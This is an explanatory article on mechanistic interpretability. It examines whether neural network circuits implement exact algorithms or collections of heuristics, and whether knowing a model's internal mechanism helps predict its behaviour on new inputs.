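|---|---|---|
| Copying the neurons' activity from a prompt with another start year has the effect that greater-than predicts | Always | Only if the other start year ends in 0 |
| One variable determines the answer for every input | Yes, the start year | Yes, the start year rounded down to a multiple of 10 |
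| The description is shorter than a table of cases | Yes | Yes |
| A rule that fits start years ending in 0 also fits the others | Yes | No |
| Pattern of errors | No errors | More errors for start years with a higher last digit |

Both circuits have a common variable and a short description, so the second and third criteria don't separate them. The smaller circuit's description, however, is of the wrong rule. That circuit is an exact algorithm for choosing a year later than the rounded-down start year, but only a heuristic for choosing a year later than the start year itself. The first and fourth criteria separate the circuits only if researchers test the right inputs. The start years 10, 20 and so on up to 90 wouldn't reveal the difference, because both circuits always favour the valid years on them.

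Errors can help tell the two apart because different procedures fail on different inputs. An exact comparison disturbed by random noise would sometimes favour a year just before the start year, whatever the start year's last digit. The circuit with nine thresholds often fails when the start year is 49 but never when it is 50.

The same reasoning applies to quantities. "1.1 m or 1.2 m" and "110 cm or 1.2 m" compare the same two lengths. A model that converted both lengths exactly and then compared them imprecisely should make mistakes equally often on both questions. A model that added up coarse cues should do worse on the second, where the number and the unit point to opposite answers. The errors that Sasaki and colleagues found fit the coarse-cue model better. But an imprecise conversion would also make the second question harder, so the errors alone can't settle which method a model uses.

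### Partial matches and combined algorithms

Causal abstraction, the test that researchers applied to Alpaca's price checks, makes the first criterion precise. It relies on matching a variable in the proposed algorithm to part of the network's activations.

Suppose the proposed algorithm for X + Y + Z first adds X and Y. For 2 + 3 + 4, the intermediate sum is 5 and the answer is 9. If researchers replace that sum with the one from 5 + 1 + 7, which is 6, the answer should change to 10. The share of swaps that have the predicted effect is called the interchange intervention accuracy, or swap accuracy for short.

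Networks often match an algorithm only in part. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2021) tested whether networks followed a proposed algorithm for judging logical relations between sentences. It reports that a model based on BERT, an earlier language model, partially followed it, while less accurate models did not.

A partial match is hard to interpret. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) point out in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* that a swap accuracy of 70% might mean the algorithm is mostly right or completely misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 small until it could add any three numbers from 1 to 10, then looked in each layer for the separate numbers, the partial sums and the total.

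The researchers could find each number separately up to layer 4, but only the total by layer 11. In the layers between, X + Y matched better than the other partial sums, probably because GPT-2 processes text from left to right and can't use Z while processing Y. But no partial sum matched fully, and the researchers concluded that a single layer represents different quantities for different inputs.

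They therefore combined several algorithms, each covering its own group of inputs. If no algorithm fits an input, that input goes to a trivial model, which specifies no intermediate steps and so can't be wrong about them. Sending more inputs to the trivial model makes the combined description more accurate but less explanatory.

In a second task, GPT-2 evaluated 64 logical expressions such as "not (not X and Y)". With perfect swap accuracy, one combination of algorithms covered 75% of the expressions and another covered 88%, while the separate algorithms covered at most half. When the required swap accuracy was lowered to 80%, even the separate algorithms covered every expression.

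Some of this success is built into the method, because it groups inputs together when swaps between them work. The inputs in a group don't need to have anything else in common. If a short rule defines the groups, such as "X is at most 3", the combination is an algorithm with branches. If only a list of inputs can define the groups, the combination is closer to a table of cases.

### Any algorithm can fit if the mapping is complex enough

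The result of a swap also depends on the mapping. The usual method, distributed alignment search, learns a rotation of the activations, which is a linear mapping. The definition of causal abstraction doesn't require the mapping to be linear.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a limit on the mapping's complexity, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof makes five assumptions:

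1. The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
2. The activations in every layer differ for every input.
3. In every layer, some set of activations leads to each possible answer.
4. The network is large enough to fit the algorithm's variables in the right order.
5. The network solves the task.

These assumptions are fairly weak. For instance, the researchers show that the second almost certainly holds for a transformer with random weights and unlimited numerical precision.

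The theorem is less surprising given that an unlimited mapping can itself perform the computation that researchers attribute to the network. The activations identify the input, so the mapping can in effect work out both inputs, calculate what the algorithm would answer after the swap, and choose activations that produce this answer.

Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this with IOI. Their algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the first or the second name was repeated. They tested it on four Pythia models with 31 to 410 million parameters, using a small neural network as the mapping. Only the two larger models had learned the task. Yet the mapping achieved near-perfect swap accuracy in models of all four sizes with random weights.

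The 410-million-parameter model began to learn IOI after about 3,000 training steps, but a complex mapping worked almost perfectly at every stage of training. A linear mapping worked nearly as well only once the model was fully trained. The models with random weights don't meet the theorem's fifth assumption, so the experiment covers a case that the theorem doesn't.

When the researchers trained the mappings on one set of names and tested them on another, swap accuracy was low. The mappings did well on held-out examples when the names could overlap, so testing on new sentences alone is a weaker check.

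### Which mappings should count?

Philosophers have debated a similar problem for decades. Hilary Putnam in 1988 and John Searle in 1992 argued that simple definitions of "implementing a computation" are trivial, because a physical system can count as implementing almost any computation under a suitable mapping.

Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, reply that a mapping can establish implementation in a minimal sense without providing a good explanation. They discuss a task with two pairs of objects. The answer is "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does. Consider two circuits for it:

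- The first works out whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.
- The second computes the final answer directly from all four objects. It also works out whether the first pair matches but doesn't use the result.

The second circuit never computes whether the second pair matches, but a mapping can recover this from what it does compute. If the first pair matches and the answer is "yes", the second pair must match too. With suitable interventions, the second circuit therefore counts as implementing the first circuit's algorithm.

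Geiger and colleagues accept this conclusion because the mapping lets researchers control the circuit as the algorithm predicts. But they argue that we usually want an explanation to predict what a system will do in new cases. Suppose a child solves the task with shapes and faces and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If the child uses the first circuit's algorithm, they should also be able to solve the task with arrows, because "this pair matches" can apply to any kind of object. A mapping gives no reason to expect this if its variables aren't part of how the system works.

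Geiger and colleagues therefore recommend restricting the mappings when the aim is explanation. Linear mappings are a common choice, partly because later components can easily use information in linear form. They don't propose linear mappings as a universal standard, since the right restriction may depend on the system and the task.

### Linear mappings can create false variables

A linear mapping can also produce a variable that the model doesn't use. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) explains this with a thought experiment that adds one neuron to a language model. The neuron's value is −1 if the subject of the sentence is masculine and +1 if it is feminine. The neuron has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the output. The same layer also has a direction that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural.

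Suppose researchers patch along the diagonal between these two directions. Replacing "man" with "woman" changes the neuron's value by 2. The patch divides this change equally between the two directions, so it also moves the activation by 1 along the verb direction. If that is enough to make the verb plural, the model writes "The woman next to the counter are", and the subject's gender appears to control the verb, even though the original model has no such connection.

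The researchers found a linear mapping that made this connection in Pythia 1B. That algorithm is implausible for English, but they found the same problem with a plausible variable, the carried 1 in addition. In 27 + 64 = 91, the units add up to 11, so a 1 is carried to the tens. Replacing this carry with the lack of one from 18 + 11 should change the answer to 81.

Rotations alone don't locate such a variable in Llama 3.1 8B. When the researchers allowed an additional linear transformation of two dimensions, they found one that passed the swap test well. But removing both dimensions only lowered the model's addition accuracy from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%.

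Self-repair could hide some of the damage, as the researchers acknowledge, but two other results suggest that the model doesn't really use the carry variable. The researchers could use the same carry information to change answers by amounts other than 10, which makes no sense for a carry. The direction that separated sums with and without a carry was also at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions could coincide for a variable that the model does use, such as whether a subject is singular or plural.

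A successful swap shows that researchers can control the answer through a variable, but not that the model normally uses that variable to produce it. Ablation is a partly independent check on whether it does.

### Several algorithms can fit perfectly

Even an exhaustive search may not identify a single algorithm. For the tiny XOR network of Méloux and colleagues, the two candidate algorithms had a total of 159 perfect matches, each linking an algorithm's variables to the network in a different way. When the researchers widened the hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of perfect matches rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of the networks had only one perfect match.

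They also trained a larger network to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. Preferring the simplest explanation didn't single out one in their experiments, and they doubt that one extra component is a good reason to reject an otherwise valid explanation.

Méloux and colleagues leave open whether an explanation has to be unique. Classical mechanics has two formulations, Lagrangian and Hamiltonian, that describe the world in different terms but make the same predictions. Someone who wants to predict or control a network may likewise accept any explanation that lets them do so.

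These results are a bigger problem for telling algorithms apart than for telling them from heuristics. Apart from added noise, XOR has only four possible inputs, and all the explanations are correct on all four. A heuristic, by contrast, fails on at least one input in its domain, so researchers can in principle identify it by finding such an input. XOR is also a poor test of whether a description is shorter than a table of cases, because the table has only four rows.

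### Does OthelloGPT have a board model or a bag of heuristics?

The board game Othello is a better test of short descriptions. OthelloGPT is an eight-layer transformer with 25 million parameters, trained on lists of random legal moves to predict which moves are legal next. Its input never includes the board.

Researchers first interpreted Othello-GPT as having an internal model of the board. Linear classifiers could identify from its activations whether each square was empty, held one of the current player's pieces or held one of the opponent's. When researchers edited the activations to represent a different board, Othello-GPT predicted moves that were legal on that board.

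*OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, an interim report from July 2024, examines how the model works out the board and then the legal moves. For the first step, the researchers found a rule that shifts the model's estimate of B4, C4 and D4 towards "opponent's piece" when a player moves to A4 while B4 and C4 are occupied. The rule applies regardless of who owns the pieces on B4 and C4, so it is sometimes wrong, and later layers have to correct it.

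The second step is more orderly. A move is legal if a straight line of opposing pieces lies between the empty square and one of the player's own pieces. An 8-by-8 board allows 1,036 such patterns. The researchers found 610 neurons that each detected a group of these patterns almost perfectly. Neurons in layers 4 to 6 covered 75.2% of the patterns at this strict standard and 90.6% at a looser one.

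Other neurons responded mainly to the number of moves played so far. This number helps predict legal moves, since a corner can't be legal in the first few turns, but it doesn't show where the pieces are. The researchers' best guess was that OthelloGPT relies on many independent heuristics, although they couldn't rule out that it had also learned a single short algorithm.

The pattern neurons resemble the threshold neurons in the year example. Each neuron handles a few local cases, but all 1,036 patterns can be derived from a one-sentence rule about lines of pieces. Neurons that detected every pattern and combined the results correctly would implement an exact rule with a short description.

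A reader commenting on the report makes a similar point about ordinary software. A program that checks for legal moves might consist of a few nested loops, but the computer running it performs a long series of local checks. If these checks all ran at once, as they might in a transformer, they could easily look like a collection of unrelated rules.

The comment suggests a standard from the theory of circuits. Each circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so adding longer numbers requires a larger circuit. Theorists call a family of circuits uniform if one program can generate the right circuit for every input size. By analogy, OthelloGPT's rules might count as an algorithm if a short description could generate them.

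By this standard, failure on new inputs is evidence against a proposed algorithm only if the algorithm is supposed to cover those inputs. A circuit for exact two-digit addition isn't a bag of heuristics just because it can't add three-digit numbers. Researchers have to test it on new pairs of two-digit numbers.

OthelloGPT seems closer to an algorithm when it works out the legal moves from the board than when it works out the board itself. A short description could generate the pattern neurons, but it would be harder to find one that also included the rule for A4, which is sometimes wrong and relies on later corrections.

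The architecture may explain some of this difference. Another reader points out that updating the board move by move could take 60 steps, but the model has only eight layers. The model also can't feed a finished estimate of an earlier board back into its early layers. So partial rules that later layers correct may be close to the best method it has.

The two descriptions of OthelloGPT are therefore compatible. "Board model" refers to the variables the model represents and uses, while "bag of heuristics" refers to how it computes them.

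### A real distinction or a matter of degree?

Some researchers treat whether a network uses an algorithm or a collection of heuristics as a question that experiments can answer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (2024), Jenner, Kapur and colleagues asked whether the chess network Leela Chess Zero considers future moves or relies only on simple heuristics. Only a network that looks ahead needs to represent future moves. They found that Leela represents the best future moves and that, in certain positions, its choice depends heavily on these representations. This is evidence that Leela doesn't rely on heuristics alone, though it may still rely on them in other positions.

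Others think the distinction depends partly on the level of description and the purpose of the explanation. For example, the helix and bag-of-heuristics accounts of addition can both be true of the same neurons. Geiger and colleagues also argue that a simple algorithm with an occasional exception may explain a network better than a complicated one that fits every case, because we can then treat the exception as a mistake rather than as part of the procedure. But no obvious number of exceptions turns an imperfect algorithm into a heuristic.

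Whether a circuit counts as an algorithm or a collection of heuristics can depend on the rule, the domain, the level of detail and the kinds of mapping that researchers choose to accept. Once they have made these choices, experiments can prove their claims wrong. For example, the claim that the circuit with nine thresholds computes greater-than for all two-digit start years is false, because the circuit fails for a start year of 49.

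It is a matter of judgement how many exceptions to tolerate, but their pattern is informative. OthelloGPT's top choice is an illegal move about 0.01% of the time. The 2024 report suggests checking whether these errors occur in rare positions that the heuristics handle badly. That would support the bag-of-heuristics account, whereas errors unrelated to gaps in the heuristics would fit better with an exact algorithm disturbed by noise.

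## Does knowing the mechanism help predict behaviour on new inputs?

An algorithm should keep working on untested inputs in its domain, while a heuristic should fail when its cue is missing or misleading. If so, someone who knows how a model does a task can predict its behaviour on new inputs better than someone who knows only its past scores.

A prediction about new inputs could be about whether accuracy will fall, which inputs the model will get wrong, or which wrong answer it will give. The imprecise positional mechanism in entity binding suggests all three kinds of prediction: accuracy will be lower on longer lists, most mistakes will be in the middle, and the wrong answers will be neighbouring items.

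"New" can mean unlike the model's training data or unlike the prompts that researchers used to find the mechanism. In studies of pretrained models, it usually has the second meaning, because researchers often don't have access to the training data.

### Did the model use its usual mechanism?

Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, tried to predict which answers a model would get wrong after a change to the prompt. They gave Llama 3 8B Instruct five tasks:

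- IOI, with an explicit instruction to output the name that isn't repeated
- deciding whether a price lies between two limits
- naming the country a city is in
- multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad set of exam questions
- obeying an instruction to reveal nothing about Harry Potter when asked which book a passage comes from

For each task, the researchers searched the model's activations for the main variable of an algorithm proposed in earlier research. In indirect object identification (IOI), this variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. They then changed the prompts in ways that shouldn't matter, such as using a different currency sign or Chinese names.

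The researchers' main method, counterfactual simulation, tests whether the variable still works on the changed prompt. Suppose the model answers a prompt about two Chinese poets with the name listed first. The researchers copy the position variable from that run into several ordinary prompts that the model is known to answer correctly. If the model then answers those prompts with the name listed first, the poets' prompt produced a normal "first" signal, and the method predicts that the original answer was right. The score is the share of these runs that give the expected answer.

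Value probing, a method that takes less compute, trains a linear classifier to read the variable's value from ordinary prompts. It predicts that the model will answer a new prompt correctly if the classifier assigns a high probability to any single value.

The researchers compared these methods with two that ignore the variable's causal role. One uses the model's confidence, the probability it gave its own answer. The other trains a classifier to tell right answers from wrong ones using the activations at the last token of the prompt. The table gives each method's AUC-ROC, which is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5. For confidence and counterfactual simulation, the table shows the best version the researchers tried.

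| Change to the prompt | Model's accuracy | Confidence | Last-token classifier | Value probing | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices: another currency sign | 96% → 91% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| IOI: Chinese names | 98% → 83% | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| Cities: prompt in Japanese | 90% → 86% | 0.91 | 0.81 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| MMLU: a distracting extra option | 65% → 55% | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.77 | 0.81 |
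| Harry Potter: reworded question | 97% → 92% | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.77 |

Counterfactual simulation performed best on eight of the ten changes tested, and value probing was much less consistent. Simulation's advantage was largest on the IOI and price tasks, where researchers know the most about the mechanism. For MMLU, the proposed algorithm covers only how the model selects an option, not how it answers questions about law or algebra.

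On the original prompts, methods that ignored causal role did slightly better than simulation on three of the five tasks. In another experiment, simulation's advantage depended on how much the model's accuracy fell. The prompt gave two example cities from the same country, then asked about a city elsewhere. With examples from Vietnam, the model's accuracy hardly fell, and confidence and simulation both scored 0.93. With examples from Suriname, accuracy fell from 90% to 72%, and confidence scored 0.74 while simulation still scored 0.93.

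These results are good evidence that a known variable can help identify wrong answers, but the method doesn't forecast them. It needs the model's internal state on the new prompt, so the model has to process that prompt first. The researchers had also already seen that the changes they chose lowered accuracy, so they didn't predict whether it would fall.

The near-perfect IOI score also needs some caution. Huang and colleagues allow the expected position to come from either the prompt or the model's answer. Getting it from the prompt requires solving the task, and anyone who has done that can simply check the model's answer. Using the model's answer instead avoids this but would miss cases where the model computed the wrong position and then followed it.

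A variable can also pass the swap test and still be a poor predictor. Some early-layer representations strongly affected the answer but were of little use for telling right answers from wrong ones. The researchers suggest that the model computes these representations easily whether or not it goes on to answer correctly.

The method also doesn't show whether the model computes its variable by an algorithm or by heuristics. In IOI, GPT-2 small gets much of its position signal from the word "and", and a variable computed by such a heuristic could still be used to detect when the usual mechanism has failed.

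### Which rule will a model follow?

Researchers can study new inputs in the stricter sense if they train the models themselves. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fitted all the training strings:

- Counting: accept a string if it has as many opening brackets as closing ones.
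- Nesting: accept it if the numbers are equal and, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones.

| String | Counting rule | Nesting rule | Where it appeared |
|---|---|---|---|
| `(())` | Accept | Accept | Training |
| `(()))` | Reject | Reject | Training |
| `())(` | Accept | Reject | Test only |

All 270 models classified at least 99% of familiar strings correctly, but they differed on the new kind. Sixty-six accepted every new string, as the counting rule requires. Another 28 rejected at least 90% of them, but only three of these rejected them all, as the nesting rule requires.

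Eighteen models instead accepted a new string if it began with an opening bracket and rejected it otherwise. They can't have relied on this heuristic for familiar strings, because it wrongly accepts about half of those they should reject. The researchers suggest that it came from a circuit left over from early training, which the models had learned to suppress only on familiar strings. All 18 models had a single layer, and the researchers trained them without weight decay, the penalty that removed the memorised answers in the modular addition network.

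These 18 models show that a mechanism found on familiar inputs may not carry over to new ones. A researcher could correctly describe how one of them handles every familiar string and still be wrong about new strings, because the model uses a different mechanism for those.

Li and colleagues then looked for signs of the nesting rule using only familiar strings. In some attention heads, the attention from the end of the string separated positions where closing brackets outnumbered opening ones from all other positions. They called a head hierarchical if it did this for at least 80% of the relevant strings. Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head rejected most of the new strings, but only 68% of those that rejected most of the new strings had such a head.

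The researchers also tested predictions on models they had set aside. One comparison used only the training settings, such as the number of layers. Another used five general attention statistics defined without reference to nesting, such as the largest attention weight. The table gives the AUC-ROC for identifying models that follow the nesting rule.

| Basis for the prediction | Models with familiar settings | Models with unfamiliar settings |
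|---|---|---|
| Has a hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Training settings alone | 0.95 | 0.54 |

When models with the same settings have already been observed, predictions are more accurate without the attention heads. The heads help with new combinations of settings, where the settings alone predict little better than chance. But the general statistics did slightly better than the hierarchical heads in both columns, so recognising the pattern as a sign of nesting didn't improve the predictions.

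### A sign that isn't a cause

A head that predicts the nesting rule does not necessarily help carry it out. Li and colleagues tested this by making every head spread its attention evenly, which removed the attention patterns. They distinguished two types of hierarchical head. One always attends more to positions that break the nesting rule, while the other does so only if closing brackets also outnumber opening ones at the end of the string.

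Models with the first type of head followed the nesting rule less closely after the ablation, as we would expect if those heads help to apply it. Models with the second type followed it more closely. The presence of the second type therefore predicts that a model will follow the nesting rule, even though these heads make it follow the rule less closely. Ablating one head at a time had smaller effects in the same directions.

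Ablating the heads lowered accuracy on familiar strings by an average of only 0.6%, even in models whose answers to new strings changed a lot. Someone who tested only on familiar strings would have concluded that the heads hardly mattered.

The researchers found another sign of this kind in 79 larger models, with about 19 million parameters each, that turn statements into questions. In training, moving the first auxiliary verb to the front always gave the right question, and so did moving the main clause's auxiliary. The two rules give different results for "My dog who doesn't sing does dance":

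- First auxiliary: "Doesn't my dog who sing does dance?"
- Main auxiliary: "Does my dog who doesn't sing dance?"

Models with an early attention head that attended to the main auxiliary were more likely to move that auxiliary, and the presence of such a head predicted this behaviour with an AUC-ROC of 0.76. Yet ablating those heads changed the models' behaviour on new sentences by less than one percentage point on average.

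Both experiments predict which mistake a model will make, as well as whether it will make one. A model that follows the first-auxiliary rule should produce the ungrammatical question above, not just any wrong question. But a successful prediction doesn't prove that researchers have found the mechanism. Li and colleagues compare their approach to genetics, where red hair can help predict a person's response to painkillers.

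This approach also requires many models trained on the same task, whose behaviour on new inputs is already known, to establish which signs go with which rule. Nobody has hundreds of versions of a large commercial model to compare. And the researchers knew both candidate rules from the start, so they could have identified a model's rule by testing it on a few strings such as `())(`.

### Consistent circuits and consistent accuracy

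An algorithm for addition should work in much the same way for long and short numbers. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, turned this idea into a measure. For each type of problem within a task, Sun estimated how much ablating each connection would harm the model's performance and ranked the connections accordingly. Circuit stability is the average correlation between these rankings across pairs of problem types. A correlation of 1 means that two rankings are identical, and 0 means that they are unrelated.

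Sun first applied this to addition in Gemma 2 2B, using numbers with one to eight digits, which gave 64 combinations of lengths. At a correlation threshold of 0.6, the combinations fell into about five groups. Sums with the longer number first, such as 48,213 + 76, were in a different group from sums with the longer number second, such as 76 + 48,213. The model was generally more accurate when the longer number came first, sometimes by more than 20%.

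If a model has a general method for addition, the order of the numbers shouldn't matter. But different rankings don't show that the model adds by different methods, since Makou and colleagues found that circuits with different connections could be almost interchangeable. Sun acknowledges that the measure ignores similarities between algorithms, but defends it by arguing that duplicate mechanisms are themselves a sign of poorer generalisation. The number of groups also depends on the threshold, and at 0.4 all 64 combinations formed a single group.

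In a second test, phi-1.5, a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, evaluated logical expressions. Adding brackets to an expression that contains only "not" and a truth value never changes the answer, so "not not True" and "not (not True)" are both true. But the model's circuits differed significantly between expressions with and without brackets, and adding brackets reduced its accuracy by 40%.

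In expressions that also contain "and", brackets can change the answer. For example, "not True and False" is false, while "not (True and False)" is true. Here too, the circuits differed significantly, but accuracy stayed about the same. Sun argues that a model should treat the two forms differently in this case, so stability isn't always desirable.

That is reasonable, but it limits what the measure can predict. A significant difference between circuits went with a large drop in accuracy in one case and stable accuracy in the other. A researcher has to know in advance whether the task calls for treating both forms the same way, and could then test the model on both directly.

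Sun also found that prompting two models with 8 to 9 billion parameters to write out their reasoning raised both circuit stability and accuracy on sports questions. In all these experiments, Sun measured circuits and accuracy on the same kinds of problem, so the results show that the two are related, but not whether circuits for short sums can predict accuracy on long ones.

### Circuits with a guarantee

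In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) looked for circuits that depend less on the prompts used to find them. Their method deletes most of the prompts at random, runs an ordinary circuit search on the rest, and repeats this 1,000 times. It keeps a connection only if the search selects it consistently.

This procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If p is the probability of deleting each prompt and τ is the share of searches that must select a connection, the decision to keep that connection stays the same after any r changes to the set of prompts, where

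r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

For IOI in GPT-2 small, the researchers used p = 0.95 and τ = 0.9, so r = log 0.6 / log 0.95 = 9.96, which rounds down to 9. With 99.9% confidence, the method would still keep the same connections if someone added, removed or replaced up to nine of the 100 prompts.

The guarantee covers the result of the search, not the model's behaviour. To see whether the circuits also worked on new inputs, Anani and colleagues tested them on prompts with distracting text added. In one set of IOI prompts, the characters repeatedly discussed an object before one gave it to the other. GPT-2 small gave the right name for 79% of these prompts, an ordinary circuit for 85%, and the certified circuit for 91%.

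On 100 test prompts, the model made 21 errors and the certified circuit made nine. The researchers count this as an improvement, but a circuit that outperforms the model is a poor guide to when the model will fail. This one reproduced at most nine of the model's 21 errors.

The gap was even larger for an image classifier tested on photographs selected to fool such systems. The full model recognised 7% of them, while the certified circuits scored 94%. But each circuit was run only on images of the class it was meant to recognise. Using the crocodile circuit on photographs of crocodiles reveals part of the answer, much as S2 hacking does in IOI.

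The certified circuits were also smaller than ordinary ones. On the year comparison, for example, the certified circuit needed 0.8% of GPT-2's connections on the changed prompts, while the ordinary one needed 4%. But the researchers reported each circuit at the size where it scored highest on the test in question. The results show that a small circuit can work on the changed prompts, but someone who hadn't seen them wouldn't have known which size to choose.

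### A contest to predict robustness

Štefánik, Mondorf and colleagues' proposal for the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) describes a contest, launched that year, in which entrants forecast the behaviour of much more capable models. They are given a mathematical olympiad problem that a model solves and have to predict whether it would still succeed after a particular kind of change, such as rewording the problem, renaming its variables, adding irrelevant information or introducing typing errors.

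The organisers' early tests show that changing how a problem is written can lower even strong models' accuracy. Rewording one problem reduced GPT-5.2's accuracy on it from 100% to 60%, and adding typing errors to another reduced Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 60% to 30%. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such drops occur.

The proposal also reports pilot results for two simple classifiers that don't rely on a known mechanism, both tested on an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model. One used the model's activations at the end of the problem and was right 58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The other used signs of the model's confidence while it wrote out its reasoning and was right 69% of the time. The results varied by about 8 and 10 percentage points between subsets of the data, so the second classifier's lead is uncertain.

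The contest lets teams use activations, output probabilities or other behavioural signals, so it could directly compare these sources of evidence. Štefánik and colleagues scheduled the final leaderboard for 1 December 2026.

### Would ordinary tests predict as well?

Knowing whether a model uses an algorithm or heuristics is of limited help in predicting its behaviour on new inputs, because heuristics can cover a wide domain. For example, partial rules help OthelloGPT choose a legal move almost every time. To predict where such a model will fail, researchers need to know which cases the rules miss.

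To predict behaviour on new inputs, researchers also need to know when the model uses each mechanism. A model can apply a sound procedure in the wrong context, as GPT-2 does when it uses its year circuit on a sentence that requires an earlier year. It can also use a different mechanism instead, as in the 18 bracket models.

Simple information about a model sometimes predicts its behaviour as well as internal evidence does, or better. Confidence predicted as well as counterfactual simulation when the examples came from Vietnam, and training settings predicted better than attention heads when other models with the same settings were available. In both studies, the internal evidence helped most clearly after a larger change, when prediction is also most useful.

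But neither Huang and colleagues nor Li and colleagues compared their methods with the obvious alternative of testing the model on a small sample of the new inputs and assuming it will perform similarly on the rest. With 100 Chinese-name prompts, for instance, a researcher could estimate the drop in accuracy to within about 10 percentage points. Unlike counterfactual simulation, this wouldn't identify which of the remaining answers were wrong, but it would take far less work. Simulation requires a proposed algorithm, thousands of prompt pairs to locate its variable, and several extra model runs for each new answer.

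Sampling works only if someone already knows what kind of new input to try. Knowing the mechanism can help them choose, as it did for Tang and colleagues in their work on items that move between boxes. But the failure may be milder than predicted, as it was for GPT-2 on indirect object identification (IOI) prompts in which both names repeat.
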